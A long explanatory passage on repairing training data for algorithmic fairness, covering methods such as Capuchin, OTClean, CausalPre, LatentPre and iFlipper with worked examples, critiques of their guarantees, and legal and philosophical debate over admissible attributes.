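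Ignoring frequencies would discard most of what a classifier needs to learn, so Salimi and colleagues number the duplicates. The three admitted players become admitted players 1, 2 and 3, the two rejected players become rejected players 1 and 2, and so on. They treat the number as part of the hobby and apply the rule to the numbered table. Admitted player 3 now breaks the rule because there is no rejected player 3.

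Capuchin chooses the changes by translating the problem into weighted MaxSAT, a standard problem in logic. The input is a list of true-or-false conditions, some compulsory and some with a penalty for breaking them, and the solver searches for a way to meet all the compulsory ones with the lowest total penalty. Each possible record gets a variable that is true if the record is in the repaired table. The compulsory conditions express the rule that if a department has a record with hobby 1 and outcome 1 and another with hobby 2 and outcome 2, it must also have one with hobby 1 and outcome 2. The optional conditions are to keep each existing record and to add no new ones. The solver only has to consider new records that combine a hobby and an outcome already found in the same department, since Salimi and colleagues prove that a minimal repair never adds any others.

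The repair printed in the paper deletes one admitted player and one admitted non-player and adds a rejected non-player. This makes three changes and leaves two admitted and two rejected players, and one admitted and one rejected non-player. The paper presents it as minimal, but two changes are enough, and there are several ways to make them:

- Delete both non-players, so that only players remain in chemistry.
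- Delete both rejected players, so that chemistry rejects nobody.
- Add one admitted player and one rejected non-player, so that chemistry admits four of six players and two of three others.

No single addition or deletion achieves independence, which requires the number of admitted players times the number of rejected others to equal the number of rejected players times the number of admitted others. In the original data, these products are 0 and 4.

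| Chemistry records | Players admitted | Players rejected | Others admitted | Others rejected | Admission rate, players and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 60% and 100% |
| Independent coupling | 3.57 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 71% for both |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 67% for both |
| Printed repair | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% for both |
| Two records added | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% for both |

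Most people would probably choose the last row, since it keeps every original record and changes the admission rate only slightly. But repairing the numbered table cannot produce it. The rule for that table requires a rejected player 3 and a rejected player 4 to match the admitted ones, so wherever a department has both outcomes, each group must have exactly as many rejections as admissions. The smallest repair to the numbered table deletes both rejected players, and a classifier trained on the result would learn that chemistry admits everyone.

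This also means that a theorem in the paper is too strong. Salimi and colleagues state that a minimal repair of the numbered table is always a minimal repair for independence. A table with four, two, two and one records is already independent and needs no repair, yet its numbered version needs three changes. Any table that satisfies the numbered rule is independent, so the fairness guarantee still holds, but the method may make more changes than necessary.

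Salimi and colleagues state that finding a minimal repair is NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and certain to succeed on every large table. They derive this from a result on matrix factorisation. But the closest rank-one table by squared difference is quick to compute, so any difficulty has to come from the restriction to whole records. They reduce the work by repairing each department separately and in parallel. They also run a softer version that gives the solver only a small fraction of the compulsory conditions and repairs the data partially.

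All three methods work less well when there are many admissible attributes. Ten attributes with five values each have nearly ten million combinations, so in a table of 50,000 people, many would have a combination that no one else shares. Like the drama applicant, they satisfy the independence condition automatically, so a repair leaves their records unchanged. The whole table could satisfy the condition even if men did much better than women throughout. A classifier that generalises from similar people would still learn to favour men, because it does not follow each record exactly in the way the definition of a reasonable classifier assumes. Grouping values into broader categories helps, but it treats some people as alike when they are not.

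### Why not just delete the forbidden attributes?

A user who has listed the admissible attributes could train a classifier on those and ignore the rest. Salimi and colleagues agree that this guarantees justifiable fairness. Their objection is that dropping even one inadmissible attribute can lower accuracy. But a repair that enforces the independence exactly cannot win that accuracy back. Writing P for the original data and P′ for data repaired by independent coupling,

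P′(Y | A, S, I) = P′(Y | A) = P(Y | A)

The left-hand side is the best prediction from the repaired data using every attribute. It equals the middle term because the repair makes the label independent of S and I given A. The middle term equals the right-hand side because coupling does not change the rate of favourable labels within each department. The right-hand side is what a classifier would learn from the original data if it had only the admissible attributes. In chemistry, both predictions are five in seven for everyone.

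Under the other two repairs, the best predictor also depends only on A, but the rate within a department can change. A classifier might then learn a rate of two in three or one in two instead of the original five in seven, and so predict the original labels worse than a classifier trained on the admissible attributes alone.

So if a classifier trained on repaired data is more accurate than one trained on the admissible attributes, the advantage must have another source. The repair may have enforced the independence only approximately, so that the classifier still gets some information from S and I. Salimi and colleagues give this explanation for the higher accuracy in their own experiments. In that case, the accuracy comes from influence that the user wanted to remove, and a user willing to accept some of that influence could also gain accuracy without a repair, by giving the classifier a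 little of the forbidden information. The other possibility is that the repair happens to help a learning algorithm that has too little data to find the best predictor, for instance by removing chance patterns that it would otherwise have learned.

A better reason to repair a dataset is that other people may use it. A statistics office that must publish every column cannot make recipients ignore some of them. If it repairs the table first, they can train on all the columns and still get a justifiably fair classifier.

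This protection covers only the label and admissible attributes that the office chose, so a recipient who trains a classifier to predict some other column gets no guarantee. The repair also removes gender differences in outcomes within each department, so a researcher who used the published table to look for past discrimination there would find none.

### Choosing features by testing them

Deleting everything that the user has not listed also discards harmless information. An essay score that has nothing to do with gender would be inadmissible by default and would go with the rest. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a way to find such features. Their algorithm, SeqSel, leaves the records unchanged and chooses columns with statistical tests of conditional independence:

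1. It keeps a feature if the feature is independent of S given some subset of the admissible attributes, which may be empty.
2. It then goes through the rejected features and keeps any that is independent of the label, given the admissible attributes and the features kept in step 1.

The essay score passes in step 1. A feature that reveals gender but has no bearing on admission passes in step 2. SeqSel drops chess, which fails both tests because it is related to gender and affects admission.

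Step 1 relies on the faithfulness assumption. Without it, two features that are each independent of gender could together predict it perfectly, and SeqSel would keep both.

The guarantee for step 2 assumes that the classifier is the best possible one, a stronger assumption than step 1 requires. Such a classifier ignores features that add nothing to its prediction, so keeping them is harmless. Real classifiers may use them anyway. Galhotra and colleagues found that a number of the features from step 2 did contribute to their classifiers' predictions. They present this as a benefit, but it also means that the step 2 guarantee did not cover those classifiers.

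Testing many features one at a time produces some false results by chance. A faster version, GrpSel, usually needs fewer tests. It tests a group of features together, keeps them all if the group passes, and otherwise splits the group in half and tests each half the same way. If five of 1,000 features are unsafe, the first step takes on the order of 50 tests for each subset of the admissible attributes, instead of 1,000.

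Both versions miss some safe features. Suppose that gender and an essay score both affect which department people apply to, and that the department and the essay score both affect another attribute. That attribute is unrelated to gender once somebody fixes the department by intervention. But it can fail every test on the recorded data, because comparing people who applied to the same department creates an association between gender and essay scores, as happened with qualifications in College II. Galhotra and colleagues leave the search for tests that would identify such features to future work.

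### Cleaning the inadmissible attributes

SeqSel has to keep or drop each column whole. Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTClean*, change the values in a column so that it no longer carries information about the sensitive attribute. Their method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. The user supplies a cost c(v, v′) for changing a record v into a record v′. A transport plan π(v, v′) gives the share of all records that start as v and end as v′. The method looks for the plan with the lowest total cost,

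Σ c(v, v′) × π(v, v′)

among those that start from the actual data and end at a distribution with the required independence.

In one example, four records have two yes-or-no attributes that should be independent of each other. The records are 00, 01, 10 and 10. Changing one of the 10s to 11 would make the attributes independent, because every combination would then occur once. But no fixed rule can do this, because it would have to change one of two identical records and not the other. A transport plan can instead change each 10 to 11 with probability 1/2. On average, this changes a quarter of the records, and each change has a transport cost of 1, so the average cost over all records is 1/4. With only two 10s, exactly one of them changes half of the time, but with thousands, the attributes end up very close to independent.

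Finding the plan that changes the data least is difficult because independence involves products of the unknown quantities, and there are many unknowns. In the full example, which has three attributes, each of the three distinct kinds of record could turn into any of eight, giving 24 unknowns. Pirhadi and colleagues therefore use an approximate method that alternates between two steps. Given a target distribution with the required independence, it computes a plan that moves the data towards the target while changing the data little. Then it replaces the target with the independent distribution closest to where that plan moved the data, using rank-one factorisation as Capuchin does.

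The first of these steps is fast because the method favours plans that spread each record over several destinations. Sinkhorn's algorithm can find such plans by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table. Alternating between the two steps always converges, but it may converge to a repair that neither step can improve even though another repair would change the data less.

For fairness, Pirhadi and colleagues enforce a different independence from Capuchin's:

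S ⊥ I | A

Costs are chosen so that the method changes only the inadmissible attributes and leaves the labels alone. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to chemistry, and 80 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women play chess. One of the lowest-cost repairs turns a quarter of the male players into non-players and a third of the female non-players into players. Now 60 percent of each sex play. A classifier trained on this data, without gender as a feature, can still favour chess players, but doing so no longer favours men.

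The argument about deletion does not apply here, because the cleaned attribute can help to predict the label even when the independence is exact. The two conditions differ because they rest on different readings of "inadmissible". Capuchin's condition stops chess from counting at all, while OTClean's lets chess count as long as gender does not act through it. OTClean's is closer to the definition of an inadmissible attribute, which restricts the influence of gender, not of hobbies. Users who think that chess has no place in admissions would still want Capuchin's.

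The main drawback appears once the classifier is in use. If it favours chess players and receives applicants' real hobbies, men benefit again, since more of them play. *CausalPre* notes that OTClean's original constraint inherently requires changing new cases as well as the training data. The organisation therefore has to know each new applicant's gender to clean their record. The cleaning is also random, so two men with identical applications may have different hobbies in their cleaned records and receive different decisions.

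### Rebuilding a large table

The *CausalPre* method goes back to changing the label's relation to the other attributes, and adds a class of attributes to the user's list. These are attributes that have nothing to do with the sensitive attribute, such as the essay score, and the paper calls them "additional". Writing W for them, the method aims at the distribution

P_fair = P(S, I, A, W) × P(Y | A, W)

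The first factor is the original distribution of everything except the label. The second lets the label depend only on the admissible and additional attributes. In a causal graph, the method removes the arrows from sensitive and inadmissible attributes to the label and keeps all others. It doesn't require the graph, because it doesn't have to separate the influences among the other attributes. It also doesn't require knowing which permitted attributes affect the label, since it can let all of them do so without losing information.

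This target is the same as that of independent coupling with W added to the admissible attributes. The argument about deletion therefore applies here too, so the best predictor under P_fair is the one that a classifier would learn from A and W in the original data. With the extra class, the user no longer loses harmless attributes by default, but has to vouch that they are harmless. The proof that the method is fair assumes that no causal path leads from the sensitive attribute to any additional attribute.

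The paper criticises earlier repairs for distorting relations that needed no repair. Its example is an employer who hires for manual labour and prefers men, whatever their strength. A repair that enforces only an independence constraint may produce a table in which every man is strong and every woman is weak. The criticism applies to matrix factorisation and to adding and deleting records, both of which can change the mix of people, as they did in chemistry. Exact independent coupling avoids this because it preserves the first factor of the target.

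The real advance over coupling is that the method can handle large tables. With 20 attributes of ten values each, the first factor has 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to count. The method approximates it with several small tables that share some attributes. For six attributes, for example, it might use

P(V₁, V₂) × P(V₃, V₄ | V₁) × P(V₅, V₆ | V₄)

No table here involves more than three attributes. The approximation treats V₂ and V₃ as unrelated once V₁ is given, and loses any relation they still have. To lose as little as possible, the method tries to put strongly related attributes in the same table. It measures how much the attributes in each pair reveal about each other, then builds the groups one attribute at a time because finding the best grouping is NP-hard. The method puts the label in a separate small table with the permitted attributes most strongly related to it.

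The program then generates a new dataset of the same size as the original. It draws values for the attributes in the first table, uses the values of those shared with the next table to draw from that table, and continues until it reaches the label. Unlike the rows of a table repaired by massaging, the new rows do not correspond to real people.

A variant called CausalPre+ mixes the fair distribution with the original one:

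P_mixed = α × P_fair + (1 − α) × P_original

The repair is complete when α = 1, and the data are unchanged when α = 0. In the chemistry example, complete repair by coupling admits 71 percent of both groups. With α = 0.9, the rate would fall from 100 to 74 percent for non-players and rise from 60 to 70 percent for chess players. Setting α below 1 therefore leaves a known share of the original difference in the training data. How much of that difference reappears in decisions depends on the classifier. In this example, a classifier that admits everyone with an admission rate above 72 percent would admit all of the non-players and none of the players.

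## What if the list of permitted attributes is wrong or incomplete?

Causal repair removes only the influence that the user's list does not permit. If an admissible attribute reflects past injustice, the repair preserves the resulting gap between groups by design. Criminal records are the hardest case, because convictions depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits offences. Yet for the COMPAS data, Salimi and colleagues listed age, charge severity and number of prior convictions as admissible, and Nabi and Shpitser also treated influence through prior convictions as fair.

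Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants each include 400 people who have offended before. Because police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, 300 of its members have a conviction, compared with 100 in the other group. Before trial, a court releases 90 percent of defendants without a conviction and 40 percent of those with one. Defendants with the same record have the same chance of release in both groups, so the data meet the condition for fairness and a repair changes nothing. Yet the court releases 75 percent of the heavily policed group and 85 percent of the other.

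If the user takes convictions off the list, no admissible attribute remains. Independent coupling then gives everyone an 80 percent chance of release. The gap disappears, but a person's record no longer affects their chance of release. That chance rises from 40 to 80 percent for people with a conviction and falls from 90 to 80 percent for people without one.

### Should prior convictions count?

The case for admitting convictions is that they are evidence of real offences, since everyone with a conviction in the example did offend. The court cannot change how police patrolled years ago, and ignoring the record would also hurt the 700 members of the heavily policed group who have no conviction. On this view, unequal policing should be fixed by changing police practice.

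The argument against permitting conviction records is that the same record can reflect different conduct in different groups. Among defendants without a conviction, 14 percent of the heavily policed group had offended before (100 of 700), compared with 33 percent of the other group (300 of 900). The court treats these people alike, although a clean record is better evidence of good conduct in the heavily policed group. The repair also makes this problem harder to see, because Salimi and colleagues measure discrimination by comparing people with the same admissible attributes, and by that measure the court does not discriminate.

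The case for forbidding an attribute is stronger when injustice has made the record inaccurate than when it has changed the person. Unequal policing makes criminal records inaccurate because they leave out more of one group's offences. Unequal schooling, by contrast, can leave some applicants knowing less mathematics, and a firm that builds bridges has good reason to want engineers who know it, however unfair the cause. Correcting an inaccurate attribute would be better than forbidding it, as the insurer in the earlier example corrected the data on drivers' liking for red cars. But to correct criminal records, the court would need to know how many offenders the police missed in each group, and its files cover only those they caught.

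Published lists of permitted attributes are inconsistent about whether to exclude attributes that wealth or race may influence. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* describes standardised test scores as often inadmissible because family wealth heavily influences them. The usual lists for COMPAS admit convictions, although race may influence them.

### Who decides, and what the law asks

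In experiments, the researchers choose the permitted attributes, often by following earlier papers. Salimi and colleagues defend their choices for COMPAS and a US census dataset as common in the literature. In a company, whoever prepares the data chooses the attributes, unless somebody consults managers, lawyers or the people affected.

Whoever chooses the admissible attributes also needs to know how the data were recorded. For the census dataset, used to predict high income, Salimi and colleagues listed education, occupation and working hours as admissible and marital status as inadmissible. They point out that the income column gives household income for married people, and that the data contain more married men than married women. A user who didn't know this might list marital status as admissible and so preserve a gender gap that comes partly from how the dataset records income.

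A similar question arises in American employment law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer whose hiring practice has a disparate impact must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000 sets a comparable test. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

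These tests apply to practices rather than to the attributes on the list. Suppose a construction job requires workers to lift 40 kilograms, but the firm hires only people who can lift 80. A user who lists strength as admissible permits this, because an admissible attribute may influence the decision in any way and to any degree. A court could accept that the job requires strength and still ask why the firm demands twice as much as the job needs. Listing an attribute as admissible is therefore not a legal defence. Showing that the attribute predicts the label well doesn't help much either, because a useful predictor may still be unnecessary.

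Federal agencies in the United States have largely stopped asking employers for this justification. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, reports that on September 15, 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its field offices to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. The commission gave the complainants letters that allowed them to sue on their own. One complainant, a former Amazon delivery driver who had said that delivery quotas effectively denied drivers bathroom breaks, sued the commission for closing the case.

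In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued an opinion that the longstanding guidelines on disparate impact "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII," according to FindLaw, a legal information site. A group of former federal employment officials replied that declining to enforce the statute does not change it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, another law firm's summary, reports their warning that employers may still face private lawsuits and action by states and cities. An employer who trains a classifier on repaired data may therefore still have to defend its list of permitted attributes in court.

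### Can gender change while all else stays fixed?

The list assumes that a user can separate gender from the attributes through which it acts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake. A causal graph assumes modularity, which means that each arrow is a separate mechanism that somebody could change without changing the others. An arrow from gender to choice of department therefore implies that gender would remain the same thing if men and women applied to every department at equal rates.

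Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the objection with religion. Attending Mass and believing in the Pope's infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of being Catholic. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave it up for a Saturday service at a temple, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. It therefore makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has on a decision while holding fixed attendance at Mass and beliefs about the Pope and the resurrection. They think the same is true of gender and the idea that mathematics is a male subject.

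Another example is an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because he dislikes them. The officer is being irrational, but this is not the kind of discrimination that the law singles out, because earlobes have no wider social importance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become a different kind of wrong. On this view, acting on gender is objectionable because of the same social patterns that a causal graph shows as indirect effects of gender. If so, a user who lists department as admissible is permitting part of gender itself.

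Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, direct a related argument at counterfactual fairness. To judge whether Nora would have got in had she not been Latina, we need a view of what race is. If race is a biological trait, switching it is easy to imagine, but they regard that view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to switch. If race consists of social relations and their history, it is unclear how one person's race could change while everything else about her stays the same. They do not reject all such comparisons, but they want designers to state which view of race they adopted, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a variable.

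The usual reply points to experiments that seem to work. In a study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers received CVs with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The experiment didn't change anyone's race, but one interpretation is that it changed the employers' perception of race. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe this as the predominant view among researchers who study causal effects. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that we cannot say what an employer perceives until we say what race is.

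Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects to the perception view for a different reason. Race may also have affected an applicant's qualifications through discrimination years earlier, and the present employer's perception cannot explain that. Weinberger instead proposes that the experiment changes a signal, the applicant's name, which is informative because employers treat it as a sign of race. Race can remain in the graph as a separate attribute with other effects.

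In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that social facts partly make up race, but deny that this rules out a causal account. They compare race to a colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, red causes the pecking, even though nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade, such as scarlet. Changing race likewise means changing some of the attributes that make it up. The causal account works if the different ways of making that change all have roughly the same effect. This approach does not settle which attributes make up race, but researchers who use it must state a view that critics can dispute.

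The objection weakens the interpretation of the repaired data more than the guarantee about the classifier. Anyone can change only the gender entry in an applicant's record and see whether the classifier's decision changes. This is an intervention on a computer program, so it needs no theory of gender. But Salimi and colleagues also describe the repaired table as "a sample from a hypothetical fair world", and what gender would mean in that world is much less clear. Choosing the admissible attributes raises the same difficulty. If choosing mathematics is partly what being a man means in our society, the graph cannot show that choice of department is separate from gender, so the user has to defend admitting it on moral grounds.

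### What the classifier and the records must be like

Even a good list guarantees fair decisions only if the classifier follows its training data closely and receives every admissible attribute. Suppose that chemistry admits 60 percent of its applicants and drama 20 percent, regardless of gender, and that 80 percent of men but only 20 percent of women apply to chemistry. These records need no repair, but if a classifier is trained without the department column, gender becomes a clue to the department. The classifier will give every man a 52 percent chance of admission and every woman a 28 percent chance, including the women who applied to chemistry.

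A classifier can also learn chance patterns from a small table. Some repairs generate new rows at random from a fair distribution. If ten men and ten women in a department each have a 50 percent chance of admission, the numbers of men and women admitted will differ by two or more about half the time. A flexible classifier may learn this accidental difference as a rule. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* offers such patterns as one reason why some discrimination remained after its repair of the COMPAS data, which have only about 6,000 records. Generating more rows reduced the remaining discrimination.

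New cases may also differ from the repaired ones. Salimi and colleagues' guarantee for new cases requires the mix of people at each value of the admissible attributes to stay as it was in the repaired data:

P_new(S, I | A) = P_repaired(S, I | A)

A classifier that used only the department would be fair with any mix, but training may not produce such a classifier. One of the small repairs in the previous section deletes both chemistry applicants who do not play chess, which leaves the rejected drama applicant as the only non-player in the table. A decision tree that splits on chess instead of department then fits the repaired table just as well, but it would reject every chemistry applicant who does not play, even though chemistry had admitted the two who were deleted. Independent coupling avoids this problem if future applicants resemble past ones.

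Repair also depends on the records covering the right people. Suppose a town has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white residents, and police stop 200 of the Black residents and 100 of the white ones. If they arrest a tenth of the people they stop in each group, a table of stops shows no relation between race and arrest, so a repair would change nothing. Yet police have arrested 2 percent of the town's Black residents and 1 percent of its white residents.

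The bias here lies in the decision to stop people, and the table omits everyone the police did not stop. In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated?*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo examine subset ignorability, an assumption other researchers proposed for such data. They argue that when unrecorded factors also play a role, the assumption holds only if the bias from selection exactly cancels the bias from those factors. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias is an important source of discrimination. They say their methods correct for it in practice, but they leave the proof to future work.

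Finally, the table may lack an important cause of the decision. If College II's table did not record qualifications, no list would help, and the repair would treat the difference in qualifications between the men and women in each department as discrimination.

### A hidden attribute for what the table lacks

LatentPre, a method from *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (March 2026), tries to recover useful information from attributes that a cautious user would forbid. In one of the paper's examples, a lender wants to predict defaults. The lender might forbid zip codes because they are related to race, but zip codes also carry information about the local economy. If a town depends on one large factory that is about to close, its residents are riskier borrowers than their present wealth suggests.

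In the other example, a university awards scholarships by predicting academic success. Family wealth is the sensitive attribute, and the university forbids test scores because richer students can pay for more preparation and retakes. A high score from a poor student may show resilience, which helps students succeed but is not recorded in the table.

LatentPre assumes a hidden attribute L, such as resilience or the state of the local economy, that affects both the forbidden attributes and the label. It removes the direct influence of sensitive and inadmissible attributes on the label and lets L take their place. If I₁ and I₂ are two groups of inadmissible attributes that bear directly on the label, the model is

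P(R, W) × P(L) × P(I₁ | L, R) × P(I₂ | L, R) × P(Y | L, A, W)

R stands for the sensitive, admissible and remaining inadmissible attributes, and W for attributes unrelated to the sensitive one. The factor P(L) does not depend on S, which amounts to assuming that resilience is equally common among rich and poor.

Since L is unobserved, many different models might fit the same records. A model is identifiable if it is the only one that fits. This takes several observed attributes, because two yes-or-no attributes supply only three independent proportions, while a hidden attribute with two states requires five numbers: how common one state is, and the chance of a "yes" on each attribute in each state. Three yes-or-no attributes give seven proportions and seven unknowns.

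The paper proves that its model is identifiable under these conditions:

- I₁, I₂ and the label are independent of each other, given L and the other attributes.
- L is independent of those other attributes.
- At least two of I₁, I₂ and the label have as many possible values, or combinations of values, as L has states.

The records then determine the model except in rare special cases, though they don't determine which state should be called "resilient". LatentPre enforces the independence between I₁ and I₂ rather than finding it in the data. It searches for a split of the forbidden attributes into two weakly related groups, then removes any remaining direct relation between them. The scholarship and lending examples each have only one forbidden attribute, so neither would meet the conditions without more columns.

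To estimate the model, LatentPre uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data with missing values. It starts with random probabilities and repeats two steps:

1. For each record, it calculates how likely each hidden state is under the current probabilities.
2. It recalculates the probabilities, dividing each record among the states in those proportions.

Suppose the current estimates are that half of all students are resilient, that 50 percent of resilient poor students and 10 percent of other poor students score highly, and that 80 percent of resilient students and 40 percent of others succeed. A poor student who scored highly and succeeded is then ten times as likely to be resilient as not, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02. The student's record therefore counts as 0.91 of a resilient student and 0.09 of a non-resilient one. The method stops when further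 rounds barely improve the fit.

LatentPre then generates a new table from the model and deletes the hidden column. The paper says this table is still justifiably fair because L is independent of the sensitive attribute. That would be right if the classifier had access to L, but a real one has to infer resilience from the remaining columns. Suppose that 90 percent of resilient rich students and 70 percent of other rich students score highly. Rich and poor students then both have a 60 percent chance of success. But a classifier that matches the new table's probabilities and uses both family wealth and score gives a poor student with a high score a 73 percent chance of success, and a rich student with the same score 62.5 percent. Changing the student's family wealth while keeping the score fixed changes the prediction, which justifiable fairness forbids.

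Removing the wealth column does not solve this. The classifier would then give everyone with a high score a 65 percent chance and everyone else 53 percent. Since more rich students score highly, their average prediction would be 63 percent, compared with 57 percent for poor students. Any accuracy gained from the hidden attribute must come through forbidden columns, because no other column carries information about it. This may still be a reasonable way to award scholarships. It resembles the insurer's use of race to correct for drivers' choice of car, and a university might well prefer it to ignoring test scores. But it meets a weaker standard than the one the paper claims.

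### What supports the independence?

The paper tests whether the estimated hidden attribute is related to sex or race in three real datasets, and detects no relation. But the model assumes this independence when it estimates the attribute, so the test mainly confirms that the estimation worked as intended. It cannot show that resilience is unrelated to family wealth, or that local economic conditions are unrelated to race.

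In the lending example, the assumption could easily be false. If most of the factory's workers belong to one racial group, its closure will hurt that group more. LatentPre would attribute the relation between race and zip code to race itself and treat the risk from the closure as equally common in every group. A lender who relied on the repaired data would then underestimate how many of the factory's workers will default.

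The independence assumption is easier to defend as a moral choice about how to treat people. A university may decide not to presume that students are more or less resilient because of their parents' income, whatever the averages are. No statistical test could confirm or refute that decision. But the university should not then treat the model's estimate of a student's resilience as a measurement, because the estimate depends partly on this assumption.

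## How does a repair give nearest neighbours the same label?

For individual-fairness repair, the user supplies a distance between people instead of a list of permitted attributes. The distance is small for two people whom a decision should treat alike and larger for two whom it may treat differently. Choosing this distance is difficult, but the repair methods take it as given.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the idea its standard form. They consider classifiers that give each person a probability of the favourable decision and then decide by a random draw. If M(x) is person x's probability and d(x, y) is the distance between x and y, then every pair of people must satisfy

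| M(x) − M(y) | ≤ L × d(x, y)

This is a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues state it without the constant L, which amounts to setting L to 1. Later papers include L to let the user set how quickly probabilities may change with distance. With L = 1, if two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60 percent chance of a favourable decision, the other's chance must be between 50 and 70 percent. Dwork and colleagues also give a version that limits the ratio between the two probabilities. It is stricter when favourable decisions are rare, since chances of 1 and 2 percent differ by only 0.01 but by a factor of two.

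The random draw lets a classifier treat people differently without breaking the condition. Imagine a line of people, each 0.1 from the next. If a classifier accepts the first person, rejects the last and makes no random draws, then somewhere along the line it accepts one person and rejects the next. Those two are 0.1 apart but have chances of 1 and 0, which breaks the condition. A classifier without random draws therefore has to give the whole line the same decision, while one with random draws can lower the chance of acceptance by 0.1 at each step.

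A classifier that gives everyone the same chance always meets the condition, even if it is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss, a number for how bad each decision about each person would be for the organisation. They look for the probabilities that minimise the expected loss while satisfying the condition for every pair of people. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Different parties can supply the distance and the loss. A regulator might publish the distance, while one lender chooses a loss that favours people with good credit and another chooses one that favours people with poor credit.

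All this concerns a classifier. Training records hold yes-or-no labels rather than probabilities, so a data repair needs a different version of the requirement.

### Comparing neighbours inside and outside the group

An early repair imitates a method of gathering evidence for court cases. In situation testing, investigators send pairs of testers with matching qualifications but, for instance, different races to apply for the same job. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, do something similar with records. For a rejected woman, their method finds the k women and the k men most similar to her and calculates

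difference = (share of those women rejected) − (share of those men rejected)

If four of the five women nearest to a given woman were rejected, and one of the five nearest men was, the rejection rates differ by 60 percentage points. When the difference is large enough, the method marks her as a victim of discrimination and changes her label before training.

The method is a local version of conditional statistical parity that compares near neighbours instead of exact matches. It corrects differences between the sexes but not other inconsistencies. If the office had arbitrarily accepted three of the five women and three of the five men, the method would change nothing.

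The nearest men may also be a poor comparison for a woman. If past discrimination lowered her salary, the men closest to her in salary are probably less qualified than she is. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) instead estimate what her other attributes would have been had she been a man, and look for men close to that estimate. Their method found more cases of discrimination than the original test did, but it needs a causal model.

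Another method based on situation testing does not use neighbours. It trains a classifier, switches the sensitive attribute in each record, deletes the records whose predictions change, and trains again. *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques* (Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran, 2025) applied this method to race and sex together. With one type of classifier, the method deleted 12 percent of the training records in the US census data and 22 percent in the COMPAS data. The test selects people near the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change reverses the prediction. It does not show that their labels were wrong, and it selects no one if the classifier relies on proxies instead of the sensitive attribute.

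### Changing as few labels as possible

*iFlipper* (Zhang, Tae and colleagues, 2023) compares similar people instead of groups. It changes labels until similar people mostly have the same one, while trying to change as few as possible.

It starts from a similarity matrix, which gives each pair of records a weight:

W_ij = exp(−θ × d(x_i, x_j)) if i and j count as similar, and 0 otherwise

Zhang and colleagues use two rules to decide who counts as similar. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, two people are similar if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. Under the threshold rule, they are similar if their distance is at most T. The rules differ most for someone unlike everybody else, who still has k neighbours under the first rule but may have none under the second. In that case, there is no reason for the repair to change their label.

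For the census data, k is 20, T is 3 and θ is 0.1. Identical people get a weight of 1, and people exactly 3 apart get e^(−0.3) = 0.74. Under the threshold rule, the weights of the pairs that count therefore range only from 0.74 to 1, so the cut-off matters more than the exact distances. Checking every pair of the 27,133 training records would take 368 million comparisons. The system avoids most of them by hashing the records into buckets, so that close records usually share one.

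A violation occurs when two similar people have different labels. The total error adds up the weights of all violations:

total error = Σ W_ij × | y_i − y_j |, counting each pair once

The user sets a limit m. If y_i′ is person i's original label and y_i the repaired one, the task is to

minimise Σ | y_i − y_i′ |, subject to total error ≤ m and every y_i being 0 or 1

Lowering m increases agreement but requires more flips. Users who want a certain level of consistency from the trained classifier can search for the m that produces it.

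A simple greedy method repeatedly flips whichever label reduces the total error most, but it can get stuck. Suppose four people stand in a row, each similar to the next, with labels 1, 1, 0 and 0. The only violation is between the second and third people. Flipping the second person's label just moves the violation one place to the left, and no other single flip helps, although flipping the first two labels together would remove it. On the census data, the greedy method reduced the total error from 65,742 to 4,576 and could go no further.

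Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the fewest flips is NP-hard. The fixed limit on total error makes the problem difficult. If the user instead set a penalty for each unit of error and minimised the number of flips plus the total penalty, the task would be a minimum cut, which means splitting a network in two by removing links with the smallest total weight. Fast exact methods exist for that problem. But as the penalty per unit rises, the total error of the best solution jumps from one value to another, and the limit the user wants may fall in between.

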